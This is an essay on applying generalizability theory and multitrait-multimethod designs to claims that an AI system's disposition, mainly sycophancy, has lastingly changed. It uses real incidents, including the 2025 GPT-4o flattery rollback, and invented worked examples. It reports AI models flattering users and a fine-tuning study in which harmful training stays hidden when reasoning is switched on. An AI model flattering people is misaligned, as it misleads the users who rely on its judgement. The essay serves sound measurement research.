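# Generalizability theory and multitrait-multimethod designs for claims about lasting dispositions in AI systems

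## What does it mean to say that an AI system's disposition has lastingly changed?

Psychologists developed generalizability theory and the multitrait-multimethod design for human tests, where a score depends partly on the person and partly on the questions, the day and the examiner, and where two tests of the same trait often disagree. Researchers have the same problems with large language models, the text-generating systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. They want to claim that a model flatters its users, is cautious or seeks influence, and sometimes that this tendency has grown, but their evidence is a set of scored responses collected under particular conditions.

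Suppose that users of a chat assistant say it has become more flattering since its last update. Their evidence is twenty conversations in one app, ten from before the update and ten from after, and one person has read them all. She marks four of the earlier ten as flattering and seven of the later ten. At least five explanations fit:

- The developer changed the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds, and the new weights produce more flattery.
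- The weights stayed the same and the product around them changed.
- The later conversations differed in topic or wording. Someone who shares a poem probably gets more praise than someone who asks about tax.
- The reader judged differently, perhaps because she had heard the complaints by the time she reached the later conversations.
- Nothing changed, and the difference is sampling noise.

Several of these could hold at once, and the twenty conversations cannot separate them.

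People rely on this kind of evidence. Users in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describe giving ChatGPT writing whose quality they already know, posing as someone else, and comparing responses from successive releases. In TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist disputes users' claims that the flattery is as bad as ever, citing five tests. The journalist and the users may all have described their own conversations accurately.

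### The weights or the product

A *version*, or snapshot, is one fixed set of model weights. A *platform* is the product or interface through which people reach a version. It includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the developer puts before every conversation), memory of earlier chats, tools, and routing, which determines which version answers.

The word "update" can refer to a change in the model or in how it is deployed. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list a more conversational personality for GPT-5.2 Instant as a system prompt update on 22 January 2026. They also record that OpenAI cut the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking on 10 January, accidentally lowered one setting in the process, and restored that setting on 4 February. In March, OpenAI made a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, the fallback for paying users who hit their rate limit, so a heavy user could encounter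 two models in one afternoon.

The best-known case of an assistant becoming more sycophantic, or more inclined to tell users what they want to hear, involved both the weights and the system prompt. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025, trained in part with a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. By Sunday the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the sycophancy, and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. Conversations collected throughout that week therefore came from at least three combinations of weights and system prompt, all under the name GPT-4o. Memory of earlier chats also made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

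That episode is also a reason to take thin evidence seriously. OpenAI's offline tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update before launch seemed to like it. But some expert testers had warned that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, complained that the model's responses had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes: a lower default for how much the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning from resumed sessions, and a line in the system prompt that capped the length of its responses. The company found no fault in its API, the interface through which programs call the model directly. The changes affected different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like a broad,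 inconsistent decline, and Anthropic's staff could not at first distinguish the reports from ordinary variation in feedback. On Anthropic's account, the responses had got worse, but the model itself was not the cause.

A product's name does not identify the version either. OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol for ordinary chats but did not change the version of the same name used in its Work and Codex products. From 7 October 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users got GPT-6 Sol in the Chat tab, while Free and Go users were to get GPT-6 Luna from the next day. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* reports that three weeks later OpenAI reduced flattering language for Free and Go accounts but did not change the main model for Plus and Pro subscribers, so users on different plans could reasonably have described ChatGPT differently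 that week.

### Prompts, raters and repeated calls

The later conversations could look more flattering even if the developer had changed nothing, because users brought different things to them. Twenty unscripted conversations differ in many ways, and even a small difference can change how a model responds. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, describes an experiment by Oh and Demberg in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' apparent moral preferences.

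A *rater* is the person, model or fixed scoring rule that turns a response into a score. Most large studies use a model as the rater, but models can also score inconsistently. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) imagines a study in which a model's rate of bad behaviour rises from 0.4% to 0.9%, and asks how much of the gap comes from the judge and how much from the model's own variability. Kaplan's first check is a null test, in which the researcher compares two independent samples from the same unchanged model. Any difference between them is noise. In the flattery case, the researcher would give the reader two unlabelled piles of conversations, both from before the update, and compare her counts. If the counts often differ by three, her original finding is very weak evidence that the model changed.

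People often confuse two kinds of repetition. A *replicate* is a repeated call with every recorded condition held fixed, while an *occasion* is a date or period of data collection. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, collected both through ordinary consumer apps, asking five chatbot set-ups twice a day for 30 days to score the long-term effect of 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5. Back-to-back runs with identical prompts differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on average, and runs on consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points. The order of the items also changed every day, so the design cannot fully separate the effect of item order from the effect of a day passing. Vasilyev thinks the order is the likelier cause of the additional difference.

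The word "recorded" in the definition of a replicate matters because a provider can change conditions that no user sees. Vasilyev identified three shifts in the services during the month that left little or no trace on the screen. On five days in September, for instance, Claude Opus 5 gave a score of zero, meaning no material effect, in 8% or 14% of its responses depending on its effort setting, compared with at most 2.5% otherwise. The cause is still unknown. Replicates from just one of those days would not have revealed the shift, since they would all have come from the unusual configuration. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots in long conversations, reports a starker case, in which the same model reached through the same interface gave very different results two months apart. A provider can serve new weights under an unchanged name, so the difference may or may not reflect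 a change of version.

Chance alone can also make it look as if a disposition has changed. Suppose the assistant flattered in 40% of conversations both before and after the update. If the conversations were independent, a sample of ten from after the update would contain at least three more flattering conversations than a sample of ten from before it about one time in eight. Using graded scores does not necessarily help. In the *Spirals of Delusion* audit, ChatGPT-5's scores for escalation, one of the harmful behaviours, had a mean intensity of 0.28 and a standard deviation across conversations of 0.44. An average over ten such conversations would have a standard error of about 0.14, half the mean.

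### Dispositions, and the range of a claim

A *disposition* is a tendency to behave in a certain way across a stated range of situations. Kaplan uses the word similarly, for a model's stable tendencies, and calls any change in them disposition drift. A *durable change* is a difference in disposition between two versions of a system that holds across prompts, platforms, occasions, languages and raters within a stated range. The system prompt patch of April 2025 changed ChatGPT's behaviour, perhaps a lot, but it was not a durable change by this definition because it did not change the model's weights.

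The stated range is easy to skip over, and I think most arguments about whether an assistant "really" changed go wrong there.

Someone who reads twenty conversations and says that an assistant has become more flattering is making a prediction about conversations nobody has observed. They expect the change to appear next week, on the phone and on the web, in Portuguese and in English, and in conversations about business plans and poems, and they expect other readers to see it too. Unless they state which conditions the claim covers, no later observation can count against it. If a critic finds no extra flattery through the API, for example, the person who made the claim can reply that it was about the app.

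In one experiment, Kaplan fine-tuned (trained further) Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason before it answers, on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning switched on, and with up to three quarters of the advice harmful, the model's behaviour on the test questions was indistinguishable from that of a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, the same models behaved steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Whether the disposition had changed therefore depends on whether the claim's range includes both settings or only the default one. The study is a single-author preprint on two small models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger ones, but the ambiguity would arise for any model whose reasoning can be switched on and off.

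Claims about different systems or periods can also seem to conflict when they are compatible. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) plotted the measured sycophancy of many models against their release dates and found that all of them were sycophantic, with only a small and statistically insignificant upward trend since 2024. That counts against the general impression that assistants keep getting more flattering, but it has almost no bearing on whether a particular update made one assistant more flattering.

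### One error term

The older way to ask how far a score can support such claims is classical test theory. It treats an observed score X as the sum of a true score T, the average that the same test-taker would get over endless repetitions of the test, and an error E:

X = T + E

The error E is by definition uncorrelated with the true score T, so the variance of the observed score X is the variance of T plus the variance of E. Reliability is the true score's share of that variance, Var(T)/Var(X). A reliability of 0.40 means that 60% of the variance in scores is error. Lin points out that the scores' correlation with any other measure then cannot exceed the square root of 0.40, about 0.63.

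E is a single term that includes everything that varies among the repetitions, while T includes everything that stays fixed, so the result depends on which repetitions the researcher runs. Repeating the same questions a month later measures test-retest reliability, and rewording them measures parallel-forms reliability. A model could score high on one and low on the other, and neither would measure the platform's contribution.

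In the flattery example, topic, wording and chance vary from one conversation to the next, so they contribute to the error. New weights, a new system prompt, a reader who has become quicker to see flattery, or a general drift in what users ask about would each shift the scores of all the later conversations, so their effects are combined in the difference between the two true scores. Collecting two hundred conversations in the same app with the same reader would reduce the error and make the difference more reliable, but it wouldn't help the users tell which of these changes caused it.

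Some theories split the score further. *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026) draws on latent state-trait theory to model behaviour as a stable level plus a response to the situation plus noise. This separates the effect of a conversation's topic from the noise, but the model still has no separate term for the reader.

Generalizability theory estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each condition that could have been different, such as the prompt, platform, occasion or rater. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), an audit protocol for the brands that chatbots recommend, uses it to work out whether an audit needs more repetitions, more models or both. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) uses it to examine whether a score describes a model or only that model paired with one instrument. The multitrait-multimethod design measures several traits by several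 methods each, which lets researchers check, for example, whether a rater's flattery scores measure flattery or something that tends to come with it, such as warmth or length.

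## How does generalizability theory divide a score among its sources?

*The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam, 1972), the first full treatment of generalizability theory, split up the single error term of classical test theory. Its main statistical tool was the analysis of variance, which divides the variation in a set of results among the factors of an experiment.

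Brennan's eight-page *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (1992) is a good place to start. In it, he describes the 1972 book as generally too difficult for a beginner and Shavelson and Webb's *Generalizability Theory: A Primer* (1991) as relatively simple. *Introduction to Generalizability Theory* (2025), a set of slides from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), uses the same worked numbers as Brennan's module. Shavelson (1991), in *Generalizability Theory and Military Performance Measurements*, explains the theory with very little algebra. Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (2001) is the most extensive treatment since the 1972 book.

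The theory starts from the idea that a researcher could have used other prompts, or tested on another day, and been just as satisfied with the resulting score. *Generalizability Theory* (Shavelson and Webb, 1981) quotes Cronbach and his co-authors, who describe the ideal score as "the person's mean score over all acceptable observations". They call this the *universe score*, and it replaces the true score. The researcher decides which observations are acceptable. In Brennan's example, one investigator accepts only college instructors with a doctorate in English as raters of an essay, while another wants high school teachers. The same pupil then has two universe scores, and neither is more correct than the other.

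### The parts of a score

Suppose a researcher gives several language models the same prompts, calls each model several times on each prompt, and scores every response for flattery on a seven-point scale with one fixed rule. The models are the *object of measurement*, meaning the things the scores are supposed to describe. The prompt is a *facet*, a condition of measurement that could have been different. The repeated calls are replicates. The theory writes each score as a sum, which statisticians call a linear model:

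X = μ + M + P + MP + e

- μ is the average over all models and all acceptable prompts.
- M is the distance between μ and one model's average over all acceptable prompts, so that μ + M is the model's universe score.
- P is the distance between μ and one prompt's average over all models. A prompt that shares a poem has a high P if it draws praise from models in general.
- MP is the *interaction*, whatever remains of a model's average on one prompt after subtracting μ, M and P. (It is a label, not a product.)
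- e is the *residual*, the distance between a single response's score and that model's average on that prompt.

Suppose μ is 3.0, one model usually scores 0.4 above it, and the poem prompt raises scores by 0.5 on average. Adding these gives an expected score of 3.9 for that model on that prompt. If the model actually averages 4.6 on the prompt, its interaction with the prompt is +0.7. If one of its responses to the prompt scores 5, the residual for that response is +0.4.

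The four deviations each average zero, and random sampling of models and prompts makes them uncorrelated. Their variances therefore add up:

σ²(X) = σ²(M) + σ²(P) + σ²(MP) + σ²(e)

The terms on the right are the *variance components*, which describe single responses, not averages. The decomposition does not require normally distributed scores (Brennan, 2003, *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*).

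### From mean squares to variance components

A *G study* (G for generalizability) estimates the components. The obvious way to estimate σ²(M) would be to average each model's scores and take the variance of those averages, but this gives too large a number. If the study has b prompts and r calls per prompt, each model's average still contains its interactions with those b prompts and the noise in br calls. The expected variance among the averages is

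σ²(M) + σ²(MP)/b + σ²(e)/(br)

The prompt effect, P, drops out of the variance of the models' average scores because every model received the same prompts. Analysis of variance uses *mean squares*, and the mean square for models is this variance multiplied by br, the number of scores in each average. The other mean squares are derived the same way. The researcher sets each observed mean square equal to its expected value and solves for the variance components, starting with the residual.

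In an invented G study, each of ten models is called five times on each of twenty prompts, which gives 1,000 scores. A cell is one model on one prompt, and the letter a stands for the number of models.

| Source | Expected mean square | Observed mean square | Estimated component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | σ²(e) + rσ²(MP) + brσ²(M) | 22.0 | (22.0 − 2.0)/100 = 0.20 |
| Prompt | σ²(e) + rσ²(MP) + arσ²(P) | 12.0 | (12.0 − 2.0)/50 = 0.20 |
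| Model by prompt | σ²(e) + rσ²(MP) | 2.0 | (2.0 − 0.5)/5 = 0.30 |
| Residual | σ²(e) | 0.5 | 0.50 |

Replicates make it possible to separate the last two rows. With one call per cell there is no variation within cells, so the bottom row disappears and the researcher can estimate only the sum of the interaction and the residual. Adding more cells with one call each doesn't fix this. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026), a study of automated essay scoring, has 14,400 scores from 300 people, two tasks, six text encoders and four scoring heads. It has only one score for each combination, so it can't separate the four-way interaction from pure error.

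The number of components grows quickly with the number of facets. Adding raters to the flattery study would add a rater effect, the interactions of raters with models and with prompts, and a three-way interaction. In Shavelson's invented example, four observers time five soldiers on three tasks (loading, unjamming and unloading a revolver) at two test stations on two occasions. This design has 31 components, most of them close to zero. The soldiers who are fast on one task are fast on the others, so a classical internal-consistency coefficient across tasks is 0.99. But the observers disagree about who is fast, and the soldiers' speed ranking also changes between occasions. Based on the components Shavelson lists, a single timing by one observer has a generalizability coefficient (defined below) of only about 0.41.

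### Errors of ranking and errors of level

A *D study* (D for decision) uses the components to project how well some other design would work. The researcher first states the *universe of generalization*, the full set of conditions over which the claim is meant to hold, and then chooses how many conditions to use, which can differ from the numbers in the G study. A D study usually needs no new data.

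Suppose a researcher plans to run b′ prompts with r′ calls on each and to average all of a model's scores. Averaging divides each variance component by the number of independent draws of it in the average. The interaction component is divided by b′, because there is one draw for each prompt, and the residual by b′r′, because there is one for each call.

The error in that average depends on the claim. For the claim that one model flatters more than another, only the models' positions relative to each other matter. An unusually poem-heavy set of prompts raises every model's score equally and leaves the differences alone. The remaining error is the *relative error*, with variance

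σ²(δ) = σ²(MP)/b′ + σ²(e)/(b′r′)

For the claim that a model's average flattery is 3.4, or that it stays below some limit, a poem-heavy set of prompts does matter. The *absolute error* is the whole distance between the observed average and the universe score:

σ²(Δ) = σ²(P)/b′ + σ²(MP)/b′ + σ²(e)/(b′r′)

Each error has its own coefficient. The *generalizability coefficient* is

Eρ² = σ²(M) / [σ²(M) + σ²(δ)]

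and the *index of dependability* is

Φ = σ²(M) / [σ²(M) + σ²(Δ)]

We can derive the first formula by imagining that a second researcher repeats the study with a new random set of prompts. The two sets of model averages would have only the M part in common, so their covariance across models would be σ²(M). Each set would have variance σ²(M) + σ²(δ). Dividing the covariance by this variance gives Eρ², the expected correlation between the two studies. Brennan (2003) adds that Eρ² also approximates the squared correlation between observed scores and universe scores.

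The denominator of Φ includes the prompt effect, which shifts all the models' scores at once, so Φ is not a correlation of this kind. It can never exceed Eρ². Shavelson's example of an absolute decision is a driving test, which a candidate passes or fails regardless of how others do. A claim that a model meets a safety standard likewise doesn't depend on how other models score.

### Twenty calls

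Take the components from the invented G study and suppose that the researcher can afford twenty calls per model.

If all twenty go to one prompt, the relative error variance is 0.30/1 + 0.50/20 = 0.325, and Eρ² = 0.20/(0.20 + 0.325) = 0.38. Adding the prompt component, 0.20/1, gives an absolute error variance of 0.525, and Φ = 0.20/(0.20 + 0.525) = 0.28.

If the researcher instead makes the same number of calls but spreads them over twenty prompts, one call per prompt, the relative error variance falls to 0.30/20 + 0.50/20 = 0.04, and Eρ² rises to 0.20/0.24 = 0.83. The absolute error variance is 0.05, and Φ is 0.20/0.25 = 0.80.

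| Twenty calls per model | σ²(δ) | Eρ² | σ²(Δ) | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 20 calls | 0.325 | 0.38 | 0.525 | 0.28 |
| 4 prompts, 5 calls each | 0.100 | 0.67 | 0.150 | 0.57 |
| 10 prompts, 2 calls each | 0.055 | 0.78 | 0.075 | 0.73 |
| 20 prompts, 1 call each | 0.040 | 0.83 | 0.050 | 0.80 |

Suppose the single prompt shares a poem, and one of the models gushes about poems but is restrained about everything else. It will gush on all twenty calls, give or take some noise. The average of its twenty scores is μ + M + P + MP plus the average of twenty residuals, and only the residual part shrinks with more calls. The researcher gets a very precise estimate of how this model responds to this poem. Even unlimited calls on that prompt would raise Eρ² only to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.30) = 0.40, and twenty calls already come close to that limit. One call on each of three different prompts gives a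 higher Eρ², 0.43.

Under these formulas, then, spreading a fixed number of calls over more prompts is never worse. Replicates are still necessary in the G study to separate the interaction from the residual, and they may be worthwhile in a D study if writing a good new prompt takes much more time or money than making another call.

The same thing happens with real data. Brennan's 2003 report reanalyses a Californian science assessment in which pupils did five practical tasks, such as classifying leaves or testing lake water, and three raters scored each one. The interaction between pupils and tasks was the largest component, at 0.493, compared with 0.298 for pupils. The interaction between pupils and raters was zero. Ten tasks with one rater give a higher Φ than five tasks with three raters (0.80 compared with 0.70), even though they produce ten scores per pupil instead of fifteen. The Spearman-Brown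 formula, the usual formula for lengthening a test, predicts that going from one rater to two on the five tasks would raise reliability from 0.70 to 0.82, but the actual coefficient is 0.72. The formula overestimates the gain because it treats all the error as if it shrank with every extra score.

Repetition does help when the noise is in the individual readings. In a study by Llabre and colleagues that Brennan also uses, forty people had their blood pressure taken three times in a laboratory, at home and at work. At home, a single systolic reading had a Φ of 0.38, and six readings would raise it to 0.79. The variance between readings was larger than the variance between people, and averaging reduces the variance between readings. In the laboratory, a single reading already had a Φ of 0.84.

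Coefficients near the top of the scale take many more prompts to reach. The twenty-prompt design has an Eρ² of 0.83. With one call per prompt, reaching 0.90 would take 36 prompts, and reaching 0.95 would take 76. The coefficients also depend on how much the models in the study differ. If the ten models had been much more alike, with a model component of 0.02 instead of 0.20, the same twenty prompts and the same error would give an Eρ² of 0.33, even though the measurement of each model would be just as precise. This is why Brennan wants researchers to report error variances alongside the coefficients. Their square roots are standard errors, which are useful even to a reader who cares about only one model. For the twenty-prompt design, the standard error of a model's level is the square root of 0.05, about 0.22 points on the flattery scale, and for the one-prompt design it is 0.72.

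Claims about whether a model is above or below a limit have their own version of Φ. If the limit is λ and the models' average is μ, Brennan adds (μ − λ)² to both the numerator and the denominator. When the average is one point away from the limit, the coefficient for even the one-prompt design is 0.70 instead of 0.28, because fairly large errors won't often put a model on the wrong side. However, Shavelson and Webb mention that this coefficient can be well above zero when the universe scores don't vary at all, so a high value may reflect where somebody set the limit.

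### Crossed and nested designs

The invented study is *crossed*, because every model receives every prompt. In a *nested* design, each model has its own prompts, which is roughly what happens when users of different assistants compare their own conversations. One assistant may look more flattering because its users share more poems. The prompt effect no longer cancels when models are compared, so the relative error becomes as large as the absolute error. Changing from a crossed to a nested design lowers Eρ² from 0.83 to 0.80 with twenty separate prompts for each model, and from 0.38 to 0.28 with one.

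Nesting raters within prompts sometimes raises the generalizability coefficient (Eρ²). In the worked example in Brennan's module, the coefficient is 0.74 when the same two raters score all three essay prompts. It rises to 0.76 when a different pair scores each prompt, because each person's average then includes the quirks of six raters instead of two. The gain is small because the raters mostly agreed about the ranking.

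A crossed design is usually better for the G study because the researcher can add some of its variance components together to project a nested design. Nested data give only those sums, which can't be separated into their components.

### Fixed and hidden facets

All the formulas so far treat the prompt as a *random* facet, meaning that the prompts in the study represent a much larger set that the researcher's claim also covers. A facet is *fixed* when a repeat of the study would use the same conditions and the claim covers only those. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) includes both kinds of facet. Every form of the Chinese exam in that study contains the same two types of task, a story and an email, so task type is fixed. The particular stories and emails would change from form to form, so those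 are random, as are the raters.

Fixing a facet moves its interaction with the object of measurement out of the error and into the universe score. In Brennan's module, Eρ² rises from 0.74 to 0.88 with the same data when an investigator decides that the three essay prompts are the only ones of interest. This narrower claim is easier to support, but it doesn't cover any other prompt. At least one facet has to stay random, or there is no generalization and every error is zero by definition.

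In the flattery example, a researcher who cares only about the poem prompt can count the interaction as part of what the study measures. The twenty calls then have a coefficient of (0.20 + 0.30)/(0.20 + 0.30 + 0.025) = 0.95. The same design had an Eρ² of 0.38 for prompts in general.

Researchers can get the 0.95 without having chosen it. A table of ten models and twenty calls has no column for the prompt, because there was only one. An ordinary reliability analysis of the table compares the variance between models with the variance between calls, and the variance between models includes the interaction between model and prompt. The prompt is a *hidden facet*, meaning that it is fixed at one condition and left out of the analysis. Brennan (2017), in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects*, calls this "the problem of one" and considers it far more common than people generally acknowledge.

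Repeating the whole study doesn't necessarily reveal it. Brennan describes testing organisations that cite a long list of high correlations between raters, each from a different essay prompt, as proof that their scoring is reliable. Every correlation on the list includes the interaction between the writers and that one prompt, so all of them, and their average, are too high as estimates for prompts in general. An additional study in which the same people respond to at least two prompts does help, and it can be small because it only needs to give an approximate size for the interaction. Likewise, if several one-prompt flattery studies happened to use the same models, pooling their raw scores, rather than averaging their coefficients, would give a crossed design in which the interaction could be estimated.

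The invented study also has hidden facets, because it used one scoring rule, one platform and one period of data collection. If the rule is harsher on some models than on others, that difference is part of σ²(M). If the rule overrates every response by one point, μ rises by one point but no variance component changes, so even Φ, the coefficient for levels, stays the same.

Jane Loevinger objected in 1965 to treating test items as a random sample, because test developers almost never draw them at random. Experts select the items, and nobody could list the population they supposedly come from. Writers of evaluation prompts are in the same position. Shavelson and Webb answer with the statistician Bruno de Finetti's idea of *exchangeability*, which lets a researcher treat a facet as random if conditions outside the study could have replaced those in it without changing what one would expect.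 The answer is reasonable, but it depends on a judgement that can't be checked from the scores. Twenty prompts that one person wrote in an afternoon may be exchangeable with that person's next twenty but not with what users type. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), for instance, treats three families of prompts as a sample from a broader universe of commonly used prompting strategies, and how far its coefficients generalize depends on that assumption.

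### Estimates that are unstable or negative

Shavelson and Webb call the estimation of variance components the "Achilles heel" of the theory. The component for the object of measurement is usually among the hardest to estimate precisely, although everything else depends on it. If the effects follow normal distributions, the standard error of the 0.20 variance component for models in the invented G study is about 0.10. The study had 1,000 scores but only ten models, which is a small sample for estimating a variance. Using forty models would halve the standard error, while doubling the number of calls would make almost no difference.

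Shavelson and Webb summarise simulations by Smith in which the errors in this component were large unless a study had at least 800 observations. The components for the facets needed at least eight conditions of each facet. Smith's smallest simulated study had 25 people. The G study in *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) had complete data on five language models, and its coefficient of 0.25 has a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88.

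An estimated variance component can be negative, even though a variance cannot. This happens when the mean square for models is smaller than the mean square for the interaction. If these were 1.8 and 2.0 in the study above, the estimate for models would be −0.2/100 = −0.002. The true value may be small and positive, with sampling error pushing the estimate below zero, or the linear model may be wrong for the data. Cronbach and his co-authors suggest replacing a negative estimate with zero and using that zero in any later equation. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability* also sets negative estimates to zero before computing its coefficients.

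That repair is sensible, but it biases the estimates and can hide how little information the data contain. A model component of zero makes both coefficients zero, and a reader could take this as evidence that the models don't differ in flattery when the study was too small to show whether they do. Shavelson and Webb prefer Bayesian methods, which rule out negative values from the start and produce a range of plausible values for each component. *Knowledge without Wisdom* uses these methods and computes its coefficients from the whole distribution of plausible components instead of a single estimate of each.

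### Repeatable scores and the trait they name

The calculations above don't test whether the scores measure flattery. Suppose the scores depend mostly on length, so that a long response gets a high score whether or not it praises the user. Some models write longer responses than others on nearly every prompt. The model component would then be substantial, the interaction might well be small, and a twenty-prompt study could report an Eρ² of 0.83 or higher. A second researcher using the same scoring rule on twenty new prompts would get nearly the same ranking, as the coefficient indicates, but the models would be ranked by response length rather than flattery.

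Brennan's 2003 report repeats the classical principle that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for validity, while noting that generalizability theory blurs the line between the two. If the universe of generalization included many scoring rules, for example, and some of them ignored length, their disagreement would appear as an interaction between models and rules and lower the coefficient. But a low coefficient wouldn't identify which rule, if any, was measuring flattery, and all the rules could share the same mistake even if the coefficient were high.

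## How does a multitrait-multimethod design show which trait was measured?

A researcher who suspects that flattery scores really reflect response length can measure both flattery and length, each by more than one method. If flattery scores from two very different methods correlate with each other much more strongly than either correlates with length, the suspicion becomes much less plausible. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned this reasoning into a general design, in which the researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods each and tabulates the correlations between all the scores.

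Scores for two traits on a questionnaire can correlate because the traits are related, or because some respondents agree with items regardless of their content. Variation that comes from how a trait was measured is called *method variance*. With only one method, researchers can't distinguish it from variation in the trait.

Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on a continuum. Both are agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait, using methods that are as similar as possible for reliability and as different as possible for validity.

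### An invented matrix

Suppose a researcher uses a questionnaire, conversations and a task to score 200 language models for flattery and caution. Suppose also that the models are independent, which is hard to arrange in practice. The questionnaire asks each model how much it agrees with statements about itself, such as "I praise people's work" and "I warn people about risks". In the conversations, human raters score the model's responses to scripted users. In the task, the model chooses between ready-made actions, such as approving a weak draft or returning it.

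| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Flattery, questionnaire | (0.90) | | | | | |
| 2. Caution, questionnaire | 0.62 | (0.88) | | | | |
| 3. Flattery, conversations | **0.28** | 0.26 | (0.82) | | | |
| 4. Caution, conversations | 0.18 | **0.24** | 0.22 | (0.80) | | |
| 5. Flattery, task | **0.20** | 0.18 | **0.50** | 0.10 | (0.70) | |
| 6. Caution, task | 0.14 | **0.16** | 0.10 | **0.42** | 0.12 | (0.70) |

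The values in brackets form the *reliability diagonal*, which shows the correlation of each measure with a repetition of itself. The bold values form the *validity diagonals*, which show the correlations between measures of the same trait by different methods.

The other values are correlations between flattery and caution. In three of them (0.62, 0.22 and 0.12), both traits were measured by the same method, and Campbell and Fiske call these the *heterotrait-monomethod triangles*. In the remaining six, the two traits were measured by different methods, and these form the *heterotrait-heteromethod triangles*. Each triangle is a single number here because there are only two traits; with five traits, it would contain ten.

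### The criteria

Campbell and Fiske give four criteria, in this order:

1. **The validity values should differ significantly from zero and be large enough to take seriously.** If they aren't, the methods don't converge, and there is little reason to think that they measure the same thing.
2. **Each validity value should be higher than the correlations of the same measures with a different trait measured by a different method.** If it isn't, whatever the two methods have in common is not specific to the trait.
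3. **Each validity value should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method.** If it isn't, the choice of method affects the scores more than the trait does.
4. **The traits should show the same pattern of correlations in every triangle.** If they don't, any conclusion about how the traits are related depends on the method.

With 200 models, all six validity values in the invented matrix differ significantly from zero. The conversations and the task correlate fairly well (0.50 and 0.42), but the questionnaire correlates only weakly with either.

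The questionnaire does worse in the comparison with different traits and different methods. Its caution score correlates 0.24 with caution and 0.26 with flattery in the conversations. The 0.02 difference is well within sampling error, but a measure of caution should predict caution clearly better than it predicts flattery.

The comparison within methods is the most damaging. The two questionnaire scores correlate 0.62 with each other, but neither correlates above 0.28 with the same trait measured by another method. A simple explanation is a *response bias*, a tendency to choose one end of the scale whatever the item says. Models that agree with most statements get high scores for both flattery and caution. The conversations and the task don't have this problem, since their validity values all exceed the correlations between different traits measured by the same method.

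The pattern criterion can't be applied here because two traits have only one correlation between them. The researcher would have to add a third trait, perhaps warmth, and check that flattery correlates more strongly with warmth than with caution under every method. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds the corollary that these correlations should be similar in size across methods, which 0.62, 0.22 and 0.12 are not.

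If the researcher had used only the questionnaire, both scales would have appeared highly reliable, and the correlation of 0.62 could have supported a theory that training which makes models careful also makes them ingratiating. Campbell and Fiske describe a similar case in humans. In interviews with 57 people, attitudes towards fathers and towards bosses correlated 0.64, which could have been taken as evidence of a general attitude to authority. But the interview measure of attitude towards the boss correlated −0.10 with a checklist measure of the same attitude.

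Most of the published matrices that Campbell and Fiske found were poor. In one study, schoolchildren rated each other on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and also took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. The peer ratings of different traits correlated between 0.63 and 0.78, while no correlation between a peer rating and a word-association score exceeded 0.16. Presumably the children's ratings mostly reflected how much they liked each other.

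The best case was a study of 124 clinical psychology students, who rated themselves and the teammates they had lived with for six days. Self-ratings correlated with teammates' ratings at 0.46 for assertiveness and 0.43 for talkativeness. But self-rated assertiveness correlated 0.48 with teammate-rated talkativeness, higher than either same-trait correlation, so even two of the best traits in the study failed a comparison. The overall pattern of correlations between traits was much more consistent between the two sets of ratings. Across the 231 pairs formed by the study's 22 traits, the correlations in the self-ratings correlated 0.84 with those in the teammates' ratings.

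### What a failure leaves open

Campbell and Fiske give several possible reasons why two methods might disagree about a trait. Both methods may be inadequate, or one may measure something else. The trait may also not be a single thing. For example, the tendency to flatter in conversation and the tendency to approve bad drafts may be separate dispositions that share a name. In the invented matrix, the other two methods agree, which suggests that the questionnaire is at fault. With only the questionnaire and the conversations, the researcher would have had much less reason to suspect one method over the other.

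Whether something counts as method variance also depends on what the researcher wants to measure. Campbell and Fiske remark that a response set one tester wants to exclude may be the trait another wants to study. A model that agrees with every statement in a questionnaire might be showing a form of sycophancy, in which case the 0.62 would partly reflect a trait of the models.

The methods should be as independent as possible. If the conversations and the task use the same topics, a model that is enthusiastic about those topics will seem to flatter in both, and the 0.50 will be too high. Campbell and Fiske accept that complete independence is often impossible and recommend varying the stimuli, setting, observers and scoring.

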